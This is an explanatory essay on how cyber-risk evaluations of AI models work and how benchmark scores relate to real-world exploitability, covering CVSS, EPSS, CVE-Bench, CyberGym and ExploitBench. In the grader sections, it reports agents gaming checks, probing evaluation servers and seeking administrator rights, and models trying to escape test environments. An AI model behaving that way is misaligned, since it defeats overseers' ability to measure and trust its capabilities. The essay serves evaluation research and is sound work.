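# What cyber-risk evaluations of AI models should measure, and how test results relate to real-world exploitability

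## What does a cyber-risk evaluation test, and what does exploitability mean?

A cyber-risk evaluation of an AI model tests how well the model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. AI developers, government institutes and outside laboratories run these tests, and the results inform decisions about who may use a model and with what safeguards. Testers normally build substitutes, such as puzzles, copies of real programs or simulated office networks, rather than let a model attack other people's live systems. Any conclusion about real-world danger is therefore an inference from the substitute, and the central question is which test observations justify which claims about real systems.

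### From a bug to stolen data

Suppose patients upload documents to a medical clinic's web server. Because of a programming mistake in the upload software, the server will in some circumstances run an uploaded file as a program when it should only store it. That mistake is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, because it lets someone do what the system should forbid. A bug that only puts a button in the wrong place isn't a vulnerability, because it doesn't let anyone do something forbidden. Vulnerabilities can also come from how a system is configured, such as when nobody changes a default password, even if the code has no mistakes.

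A flaw is called a *zero-day* while the software's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once a researcher reports it, the maker publishes a corrected version, called a *patch*, and the flaw becomes a *known flaw* with a number in the public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Known flaws stay dangerous because a patch protects only the people who install it, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the mistake was. Installation is also slow. According to figures from Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which US officials cited in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43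 days.

The clinic has not installed the patch. An attacker who scans the internet for this software finds the clinic's server and attacks it with an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to gain something. This exploit gives the attacker *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run commands of their choice on the server. The server stores no patient records, so the attacker has not stolen any yet. But a settings file on the server contains the password for the clinic's database. The attacker logs in with it, copies the records and sends them out. The whole sequence, from scan to theft, is the *attack chain*.

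Only one step in that chain used a software flaw. The database login worked as designed, but the person using it should not have had access. In Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains that attackers already inside a network often take over its core by using weak configurations and valid credentials, which practitioners call living off the land. Flaws in products are not their primary means. So a test of whether a model can exploit a bug covers one part of an attack, and often a short one.

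### Capability, exploitability and risk

The attack on the clinic would fail or become much harder if the upload page were behind a login, if the upload software ran under an account that could not read the settings file, or if monitoring cut off any unexpected program. The flaw would still be unpatched, and the attacker would have the same exploit. *Exploitability* here means how feasible it is to turn a vulnerability into a working attack on a system as it is actually configured and defended. It depends on both the flaw and its surroundings, so nobody can determine it from the code alone.

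Security organizations also use the word in other ways. In CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, "exploitable" refers to how easily an attacker can take advantage of a flaw, judged by factors such as whether demonstration code is public, whether the flaw is reachable over a network and how much skill an attack takes. Most of these factors describe the flaw in general, wherever the software runs. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit, maintains two of the standard rating systems. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls one of them "a measure of exploitability", meaning the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw. The clinic's flaw could be easy to attack in general and popular with criminals, and still be of no use against a clinic with good monitoring.

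*Capability* is what a model can do in a test. If a model writes a working exploit for the upload software in a laboratory, it has shown a capability with the tools, time and software version used there. Whether the exploit would work at the clinic depends on the login, account permissions and monitoring, which the laboratory may not have reproduced.

*Risk* brings in the attackers and the losses. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adopt the definition in an international safety standard, which combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. For the clinic that means how often someone attacks it, how often they get through and what a breach costs. Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot serve as its output. A score has no unit of harm or of likelihood.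 It also leaves out who the attackers are, which targets they pick and how an intrusion turns into damage.

They also warn against treating attack attempts as independent draws with a fixed chance of success, a warning that applies to almost any success rate from a laboratory. Real attackers adapt, and someone whose first hundred phishing messages failed will write the next one differently. A calculation that leaves this out understates the chance of an eventual breach.

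The risk a model adds can depend on who uses it and what they attack, as well as on its capability. A model that breaks very hard targets adds little risk if the few people with access to it don't want to attack anyone. A much weaker model, which would score poorly on a hard benchmark, could add a lot of risk if it let thousands of unskilled criminals run old exploits against clinics that don't patch their software.

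### How defenders already rate flaws

Security teams had to separate these ideas long before anyone tested language models. Software and hardware makers, researchers and others publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, and attackers will exploit only a small fraction of them, as NIST, the US standards institute, notes. No team can fix everything at once, so practitioners have built several tools for deciding what to fix first.

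The oldest in wide use is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The score starts from *base metrics*, which describe properties of the flaw that stay the same wherever the software runs, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker first needs an account, and how much secrecy or control the victim loses. Users can then add information about current threats and their own environment, but many never do. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that the current version fills in missing threat and environment values with defaults that assume the highest severity. A base score alone therefore describes a worst case, not the user's own system. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

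The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), the one that FIRST calls a measure of exploitability, estimates the probability that someone will observe at least one attempt to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model that its makers train on records of past attempts. Its inputs include the vendor, the type of weakness, the availability of exploit code and the amount of public discussion. Since the output is a probability, users can combine scores in a way that CVSS does not allow. For flaws with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and on the assumption that attempts on them are independent, the chance of an attempt on at least one is

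$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

If a laptop has 100 flaws, each with an EPSS score of 1%, the combined probability is about 63%. That is the chance that someone, somewhere, tries at least one of the flaws where a sensor can see it, not the chance that this laptop is attacked or that an attack on it succeeds. According to FIRST, EPSS does not account for a particular environment, the defences in place or the impact. Empirical Security, the company that generates the scores, announced a fifth version for June 2026, covering more than 318,000 flaws. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scores 0.633 on a measure of how well the system ranks exploited flaws above the others, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data. The company produced these figures itself, and they show that the forecast still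 misses a fair amount.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy. Scanning, security research and publishing demonstration code do not count as exploitation. Attempted attacks do, even if the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders. An entry therefore shows that someone made a real attempt to exploit the flaw, but not that anyone lost data.

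Absence from the catalogue is even weaker evidence. FIRST points out that a flaw is either known to be exploited or its status is unknown, because nobody can watch every system. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) acknowledges that such lists may be incomplete and that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate. It proposes another metric, which estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw.

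Attackers can exploit a flaw even when its severity score is not high. CVE-2023-24880 is a weakness in SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns people before they open a suspicious file from the internet. Its CVSS base score is 4.4, in the "medium" band. CISA added it to the catalogue in March 2023, after criminals had used it to spread the Magniber ransomware. The score was reasonable because the flaw only suppresses a warning and doesn't by itself give an attacker data or control of the machine. But suppressing that warning was useful as one step in an attack chain. A team that fixed only flaws scoring 7.0 or higher would have left this one open.

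The same rule also wastes effort. Empirical Security, which has an interest in the comparison, says a cut-off at 7.0 includes more than half of all published vulnerabilities, few of which attackers will ever use.

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that in June 2026 CISA issued a directive to federal agencies, replacing the 2021 order behind the catalogue. The deadline for a fix now depends on whether the affected machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploitation, and how much control a successful attack gives. If all four factors indicate the highest risk, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day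 group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Laboratory tests of an AI model can address two of the four criteria. Automation and control concern what an attacker can do with a flaw, and a test can measure how far a model gets with both. Testing a model can't establish the other two, because exposure depends on where a particular machine is placed and the catalogue records what attackers have done.

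### The parts of a model evaluation

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could have carried out the first break-in at the clinic. The *task* might be to read a file that outsiders should not be able to read, on an isolated machine running a copy of the unpatched upload software. A language model by itself only produces text, so the tester connects it to tools to make an *agent*, a model that can act. The *scaffold* is the software that passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the output and manages the work over many steps. A *budget* limits the time, the money, the number of attempts or the amount of text the model may process. A *grader* then determines whether the run succeeded, often by checking for a secret string from the protected file. The *score* summarises the results over many runs or many tasks.

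Each part affects what the score means. If the task description names the faulty function, the model doesn't have to find it. A model with a poor scaffold or a small budget may fail at something it could otherwise do, so testers work on *elicitation*, which means trying to get the model's best performance. They may also switch off the model's refusals, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

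The grader's definition of success matters at least as much. A co-author of the benchmark ExploitBench, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, distinguishes five levels of progress with a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. At the lowest, the model merely reaches the faulty code. Next it makes the program crash. Two intermediate levels give it growing power to read and change memory, and at the top it runs any code it likes. Application security teams, the author writes, typically file a crash as a fix without high priority, whereas defenders usually recommend an immediate patch once someone has shown full control. A benchmark that stops at the crash would give both results the same mark. (Bugcrowd sells AI developers training environments for these skills, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is a standard one.)

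Say the model reads the protected file in seven runs out of ten. The tester has good evidence that it can exploit this flaw, in this version of the software, with nobody watching and a clear instruction about what to attack. Had it failed in all ten, the evidence would be weaker than it looks, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the outcome. To claim that the model could have found the flaw unaided, the tester needs a test without the hint. To claim that it could have reached the patient records, they need a network with a database in it, and preferably someone defending it. Evaluators have developed several kinds of test that differ in which of these claims they can support:

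- Knowledge questions, often multiple-choice, check whether a model knows facts about computer security, and involve no attack at all.
- Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are hacking puzzles in which the model must recover a hidden string, the flag, usually by exploiting a weakness that the designer planted.
- Exploit-building tasks give the model a known flaw in real software and ask it to produce a working exploit.
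- Real-system tests point the model at software in which nobody has planted anything, and count the flaws it finds or the attacks it completes.
- Cyber ranges are simulated networks of several machines, where the model has to link many steps into an attack chain, sometimes with defences running.
- Studies with human participants compare people who have the model with people who do not, and the difference in what they achieve is the model's *uplift*.

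## What did the first hacking benchmarks measure, and where did they go wrong?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so anyone can run the same test on a new model and compare the scores. The first hacking benchmarks consisted of exam questions and puzzles. Researchers then moved to flaws found in real software because they doubted that puzzles captured the complications of a real attack.

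### From exam questions to real flaws

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. CyberMetric has about 10,000 questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security, and SecEval has more than 2,000 across nine fields. A program grades the model's answers against a key. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) is a large suite that combines exams like these with puzzles and simulated contests. The tested models scored about 70% on the exams.

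Capture-the-flag puzzles require the model to act. NYU CTF Bench contains 200 of them, at university level. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) contains 40, taken from four competitions with professional-level tasks. In one puzzle, the target is a login page that asks for a one-time password. The agent gets a copy of the site's files, which include a username and password and the code that checks the one-time password incorrectly. An agent that notices both can log in and read the flag, which is a string of text. The grader only has to check whether the agent submitted the correct string.

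Cybench also measures difficulty objectively, by how long the fastest human team took to solve each task in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. Without hints, none solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports a score of 54.7% on NYU CTF Bench, up from an earlier best of 22.0%. Its agent used the model Kimi K2.5, had up to 16 attempts per puzzle, and rewrote its own scaffold after a failed attempt. Much of the gain seems to come from the rewriting. Across several benchmarks, an agent with a fixed scaffold gained only 1.4% on average when it had 16 attempts instead of 4, while the self-rewriting agent beat the fixed agent's 16-attempt result by 13.6%. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and a low score may reflect the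 scaffold more than the model.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) replaced the puzzles with 40 published flaws in web applications, all with a CVSS severity of at least 9.0. The agent can pursue any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive, and a grader running beside the application checks whether it has achieved one. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives the public description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it gets only the site and the list of goals, although the flaw is already publicly known. The best agents, running on GPT-4o, exploited up to 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. (These figures are from the results section; the introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting.) In February 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex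 that the model scored 90% on a 34-task subset of the 40. That score is for version 1.0 of the benchmark, and a second version has since fixed some of its faults.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is far larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and watches for crashes. The agent receives the source code and a description of one flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The grader runs this input on the program before and after the patch. To succeed, the input must crash only the unpatched version, which ties the crash to that flaw. Human experts need roughly five hours for this kind of work. The best early results were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22.0% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. But a crash is near the bottom of the scale of exploitation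 described earlier, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can take control of a machine.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is *saturated* when models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who says that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He says the company had concluded by the end of 2025 that these benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* made the same claim in July 2026, but it relies on Axios and so isn't independent confirmation. Armadin, which sells continuous attack testing by AI agents, reached those scores with additional training and human expertise. Slater's account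 is therefore evidence that specialists can beat the public tests, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model with a simple scaffold does.

The 90% on CVE-Bench is more solid evidence, and a little arithmetic shows why such a score is hard to use. If the 34 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{34}} \approx 0.05,$$

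or about five percentage points. A model that scores 95% may be no better than one that scores 90%. The same calculation for CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks and a score of 20%, gives an error of about one point. A larger benchmark reduces the noise, but it has the same ceiling. Once models get close to 100%, further improvement can't show up in the score, however large it is.

A saturated test still gives a lower bound on a model's ability. A 90% score on CVE-Bench means that the model can exploit many serious web flaws under the test's conditions. But the test can't measure how much more the model could do, which matters more when deciding whether to release it.

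### Answers in the training data

After a competition, players often publish step-by-step solutions, called write-ups. A known flaw has a public description and usually a public patch. *Contamination* occurs when such material ends up in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer it should have had to work out.

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit contamination by choosing recent puzzles. Nearly half of the Cybench tasks appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the eight models they tested. This protection ends once developers train models on newer data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten AI agent benchmarks against a checklist of good practice. Cybench passed every check on its tasks and grading, but they found no lasting measures against contamination and no plan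 to update the tasks.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that security benchmarks go out of date as fast as people disclose and patch flaws, so a test built on last year's flaws measures familiarity with last year's problems. They add that models that can search the internet during a test can look up answers they haven't memorised. In BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, agents that had processed about 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model handles) began to identify the task as a test and searched for its specification. They also hypothesise that training on the general format of CTF puzzles could raise a model's scores even if it has never seen the particular puzzles in the test.

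It is much less clear how much contamination has inflated hacking scores. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented benchmark rather than a measurement. Wang and colleagues looked for an effect using 139 more recent flaws in CyberGym and found no strong one. Their result is reassuring about the models they tested, but those models solved only about a fifth of the tasks, so they can't have memorised most of the answers. The result is weak evidence about a later model that scores much higher and was trained after the benchmark and discussions of it had been public for a year.

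As a remedy, Abdelnabi and colleagues favour replacing benchmark tasks as organisations patch and upgrade their systems, much as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index when people's shopping changes.

### Graders that miscount

An automatic grader checks for signs of success, such as a string, a crash or a log entry, but these can appear even when the model hasn't succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found two such cases when they applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped build.

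One grading flaw involved an attack in which the intruder can't read a database directly but can make it pause before answering if a guess about its contents is right. The intruder works out the contents bit by bit from the length of the delays. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command. But a command can appear in the log without the database having executed it, so an agent could pass by putting the command's name anywhere in its request. According to Zhu and colleagues, this raised measured success by 32.5 percentage points.

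In the other case, the agent had to trick the web server into contacting a forbidden address. A gap in the test network let the agent contact that address itself, and the grader couldn't distinguish the two. The team became suspicious when agents repeatedly passed this task in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10% after the team closed the gap.

Subtracting 32.5 points from CVE-Bench's published scores would be wrong, since the best of them was only 25%. The team presents the exercise as an example of improving a benchmark during development. The exercise shows that one careless check can change a score by more than the difference between a weak agent and a strong one. CVE-Bench isn't unusual, since seven of the ten benchmarks in the review, which mostly cover coding and office tasks, had flaws in how they judged outcomes.

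Graders can also miss real successes. CVE-Bench gives no credit for an attack outside its eight goals. CyberGym requires that an input not crash the patched program, so it counts an agent as failing even when the crash exposes a previously unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues found ten such zero-days among the unintended crashes. Finding a new flaw is arguably more valuable than reproducing the known one the agent was looking for.

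Hacking tests have a further problem that mathematics tests mostly don't, because the agent is told to find weaknesses in computer systems and the grader is itself a computer system. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that breaking the test may be easier than solving it, particularly if the target is well-built software and the test runs on an ordinary server. They cite an audit in which agents told to cheat could exploit coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench every time. CVE-Bench's rules forbade attacks on the evaluation server, but some agents spent their limited steps analysing it anyway. Slater told Axios that his company sees models trying to escape the test environment with whatever access keys they can reach.

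Abdelnabi and colleagues want test builders to isolate the answers from the agent by technical means rather than rely on its good behaviour. They also suggest planting secret values where an honest solver would have no reason to look, and voiding the score if one appears in the agent's output. Before using a benchmark, builders could also spend a fixed sum, say $10,000, on agents whose only task is to cheat.

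### Puzzles built to be solvable

Even with a perfect grader and fresh tasks, a benchmark may lack *construct validity*, meaning that it may not measure what people use it to make claims about. Each Cybench task comes with a script that solves it. This is good practice because it shows that the task is possible, but it also means that the agent always works on a system with a flaw that someone can exploit within a reasonable time. The task description names the target, and nobody is defending it. A real attacker has to choose a target without knowing whether it has a usable flaw, and defenders may stop the attack partway through.

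Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a CTF task typically involves a single skill in a self-contained setting, but say that carefully chosen tasks can be good proxies for real hacking. Wang and colleagues say that such idealised settings often miss real-world complexity.

The agents in CVE-Bench had trouble exploring web applications, a step that puzzles leave out. The scaffold from Cybench exploited only 2.5% of the flaws with five attempts, even when given a description of each. Its designers had built it for focused tasks with a clear target. Many agents concentrated on the login form and never got to the rest of the site.

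*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 80 real web flaws. The study screened 20 agents, then tested the best three in depth. These did reasonably well on simple flaws in software libraries but consistently failed when the application needed several components running together. Often the exploit code ran but had no effect because the surrounding system wasn't in the right state. Performance fell by more than a third when the agents had incomplete login information. Puzzle designers usually take care of these details in advance.

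Puzzles with a guaranteed flaw also can't show how often a model would raise false alarms. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) asked six leading general-purpose models to judge individual pieces of code, and the models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones. On five purpose-built web applications with 118 flaws, the general-purpose models found 4–8% of the flaws, or 10–19% with additional security tools. The researchers develop specialised security models and conclude that the field needs them, so they have an interest in the general-purpose ones doing badly. GPT-5.4, one of the general-purpose models, also refused to continue in two or three runs out of five, which isn't evidence that it was unable to do the task.

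CAIBench provides the broadest comparison. Models that scored about 70% on knowledge exams scored 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests, where an agent must break into an opponent's services while patching its own and keeping them running. They scored 22% on robotic systems. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that a model can know about exploitation without being able to carry it out.

These percentages are not on a common scale, since a contest result depends on the opponent and an exam result on how hard the questions are. Contest results also varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the researchers matched model and scaffold, and the researchers' employer, Alias Robotics, makes one of the scaffolds. The data are from 2025. I would not read the gap as a measurement of how far models fall short in practice, but it is large enough to show that an exam score can't replace a test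 in which the model has to act.

### How far does success fall on real flaws?

The CVE-Bench paper does not report a 3.5- to 6-fold drop in performance from CTF tasks to the exploitation of real flaws, although Dahiya and colleagues write that it does. It reports the 2.5% for the Cybench scaffold, but its experiments did not test the same agents on CTF tasks, so it gives no ratio between the two.

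*CyberEvolver* allows a fairer comparison because it used the same model, kind of agent and number of attempts (16) on both NYU CTF and CVE-Bench. With Kimi K2.5, the agent solved 54.7% of the NYU CTF puzzles and 37.5% of the CVE-Bench tasks in the zero-day setting, a ratio of about 1.5. A rival method with the same number of attempts solved 43.2% and 27.5%, a ratio of about 1.6. The first agent scored 72.7% on AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing tasks (authorised attempts to break into a system), which is higher than its score on the puzzles. The difficulty of the particular tasks seems to matter at least as much as whether they are puzzles.

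The strongest models now score too high on benchmarks of real flaws for their CTF scores to be several times higher. A model that gets 90% on CVE-Bench could score at most 100% on a CTF benchmark, which is 1.1 times as much. This doesn't show that CTF puzzles are a good guide to real attacks. In CVE-Bench the flaws are real, but the model is given the target, a flaw is guaranteed to exist and nobody is defending the site, so an attack on a live organisation could be much harder in ways that neither benchmark tests.

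### Why developers still run the old tests

The features that make these benchmarks unrealistic also make them convenient. Because the target doesn't change and grading is automatic, two laboratories can run the same test a year apart and compare results. Nobody could repeat an attack on a live company under identical conditions, and few testers would get permission to attack one. The tests are also cheap to run. A full run of CVE-Bench with GPT-4o cost less than $100, although experts spent 5 to 24 hours building the task for each flaw.

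Developers use these tests to track changes in a model and compare it with others. *Feyospace-v1* (September 2026), a report on training models for cyber tasks, relies on CyberGym, Cybench and NYU CTF Bench for its numerical comparisons. Running all 1,507 CyberGym tasks after every change would take too many resources, so the team selected 200 representative ones to use during development. It keeps the harder exploit-building benchmarks for testing the limits of what its models can do. If a model's score on a benchmark falls from 60% to 45% in a week, its developer knows that something has gone wrong, even if neither score measures how dangerous the model is. The tests can also still rank smaller models whose scores are far below the maximum.

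Simple tasks are also good for isolating skills. CyberGym can test a model on the same flaw with four levels of information, from the source code alone up to the finished patch, and comparing the scores shows how much the model depends on someone else having found the flaw first. Cybench splits its tasks into smaller questions. With these questions as guidance, GPT-4o recovered the flag on the login puzzle but couldn't say which file contained the faulty password check, which the final score alone would not have shown.

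Newer benchmarks are designed to keep the mechanical grading while covering more of the work. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the approach from reproducing a flaw to discovering and patching it. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose keeping a stable set of old tasks for comparison over the years and adding a changing set drawn from recent flaws and current competitions.

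## Can the model turn a known flaw into a working attack?

CyberGym only tests whether a model can trigger a crash. Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, also start from a known flaw, but they test whether a model can go on to run its own code on the target. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, and that these newer ones revealed a large gap between the two models.

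### From a crash to code execution

Many serious flaws are mistakes in how a program handles memory. Suppose a program sets aside room for 100 characters and doesn't check the length of what a user sends. A message of 120 characters overwrites whatever the program stored next to that space. The program often crashes when it later reads the corrupted data. Almost any long message will do this, so causing the crash takes little skill.

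To gain something from a flaw, an attacker has to control the damage it causes. They first turn the flaw into a dependable tool, called a *primitive*, such as the ability to read or change a value at a chosen place in memory. Early primitives often work only in a small region of memory. Operating systems also load programs at random addresses (address space layout randomisation, or ASLR), so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know where anything is. Some programs also confine risky data to a *sandbox*, a walled-off area that limits the spread of damage. An attacker who gets past these protections can redirect the program and make it run commands of their choice.

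A flaw can be exploitable even if it doesn't crash the released software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, whose known trigger crashed only a special debugging version and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary one. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into a working exploit when several protections were off, but failed when they were switched back on. A security team that ranked bug reports by whether they crash the released product would have given this one a low priority.

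### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets along this path with 41 known flaws in V8. Lee and Brumley chose V8 because its makers have protected it unusually well and because it runs on billions of devices. All of its normal protections stay on. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Unlike a limit on hours or dollars, a limit on turns does not penalise a model whose provider has slow servers or high prices.

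Lee and Brumley divide the path into 16 achievements, called flags, in five tiers. For three of the nine tested models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of three runs. These figures are for the primary arm, in which every model uses the same simple scaffold and nothing intervenes during the run.

| Tier | What the agent has to show | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
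|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Runs the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Triggers the flaw, for example with a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Controls memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | Locates, reads or changes memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirects the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Runs code of its choice | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview would have led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 if the benchmark had stopped at tier 4, but it leads by 18 to 0 on code execution. The sandbox accounts for most of this difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, more than GPT-5.5 did, but never escaped it.

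Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models failed because of their reasoning rather than a lack of turns, since the runs stalled with widely varying amounts of the budget left. They also write that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own averages grow much more slowly. Mythos Preview needed an average of 63 turns to reach tier 5, 139 to reach tier 3 and 206 to reach tier 2. At this slower rate, a larger budget could help a model that is already making progress.

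The type of flaw mattered too. The publicly available models did best on flaws in which V8 confuses one type of data with another while running WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages. They made little progress on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Those flaws rarely cause a crash. Mythos Preview had successes with both types. A weaker model's score therefore depends partly on which flaws the benchmark happens to include.

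### How the grader resists faked progress

ExploitBench's grader verifies results independently of the agent's claims. To check a crash, it compares the vulnerable and patched versions of V8, much as CyberGym's grader does with its programs. The agent can alter and rebuild its own copy of V8, but the grader uses reference copies that the agent can't change.

The grader tests control of memory with a random challenge, such as fetching a secret number it has put somewhere in memory. It repeats the challenge three times with memory arranged differently, and the exploit has to succeed every time. To test code execution, the grader generates a random name, and the exploit must rename the program's main thread to match. JavaScript has no command for renaming a thread, so the new name is good evidence that the exploit has broken out of JavaScript and is running its own code.

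Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs from the primary arm. In 429 submissions, the agent had hard-coded a memory address, and these submissions failed when the layout changed. Agents also tried 19 times to find out about the grader or obtain administrator rights, and twice to write files outside their permitted folder. None of this earned credit. However, the strict rule also denies credit to an exploit that works two times in three, which might be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

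Random challenges don't rule out memorisation, because a model could pass by reproducing a published exploit that works out the addresses afresh each time. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they haven't excluded this. Two cases give some reassurance. Bugcrowd reports that Mythos Preview exploited CVE-2024-0519, for which no public exploit exists. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Lee said that human researchers had failed to exploit that flaw for over a year. On another flaw, the model carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complex.

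### Which result belongs to which set-up

The most widely reported result is that Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this figure combines two arms of the test. In the second arm, the software running the test sends the model automatic messages, for instance telling it to wrap up when it nears the turn limit or to continue if it stops early. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws in this arm, fewer than without the messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) and The Decoder both wrongly report that the model reached 21 "with occasional human hints", although no human gave any.

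It follows that the model succeeded on 13 flaws in both arms, on five only without the messages, and on three only with them. The combined figure can't show that the messages helped, because it covers six attempts at each flaw, while each arm covers only three.

GPT-5.5 did not reach code execution in either of these arms. It did so on one flaw in a third arm, using Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The public leaderboard later credited it with code execution on two flaws, also with a proprietary scaffold. Bugcrowd said that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on about half the flaws, but the paper reports that it did so on two of 41 in the primary arm. Bugcrowd's claim may come from the arm with automatic messages, where GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws.

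The two accounts also differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and that the benchmark's creators verified the results and transcripts. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits and had no part in the measurements. Who ran the tests probably made little difference to the scores, since the grading is mechanical and the creators had the transcripts, but it does affect how independent the scores are.

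### The later scores, and a test on fresh flaws

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, both without production safeguards. OpenAI doesn't specify which measure these percentages use. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard's main measure is the average share of the 16 flags that a model reaches, not the share of flaws that it fully exploits.

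The two measures can give very different numbers. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 flags without the automatic messages, or 60%, while 18 of 41 flaws is 44%. OpenAI's 78.5% can't be a simple count of flaws, because 32 of 41 would be 78.0% and 33 would be 80.5%, so it must be an average over flags or repeated runs. The 100% is easier to interpret, since on either measure it implies code execution on every flaw.

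Models improved faster than at least one practitioner expected. Soon after ExploitBench came out, Michael Price of the security company VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that he expected models to get about 1% better every month or quarter and to become really good in two to four years. By September, the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement.

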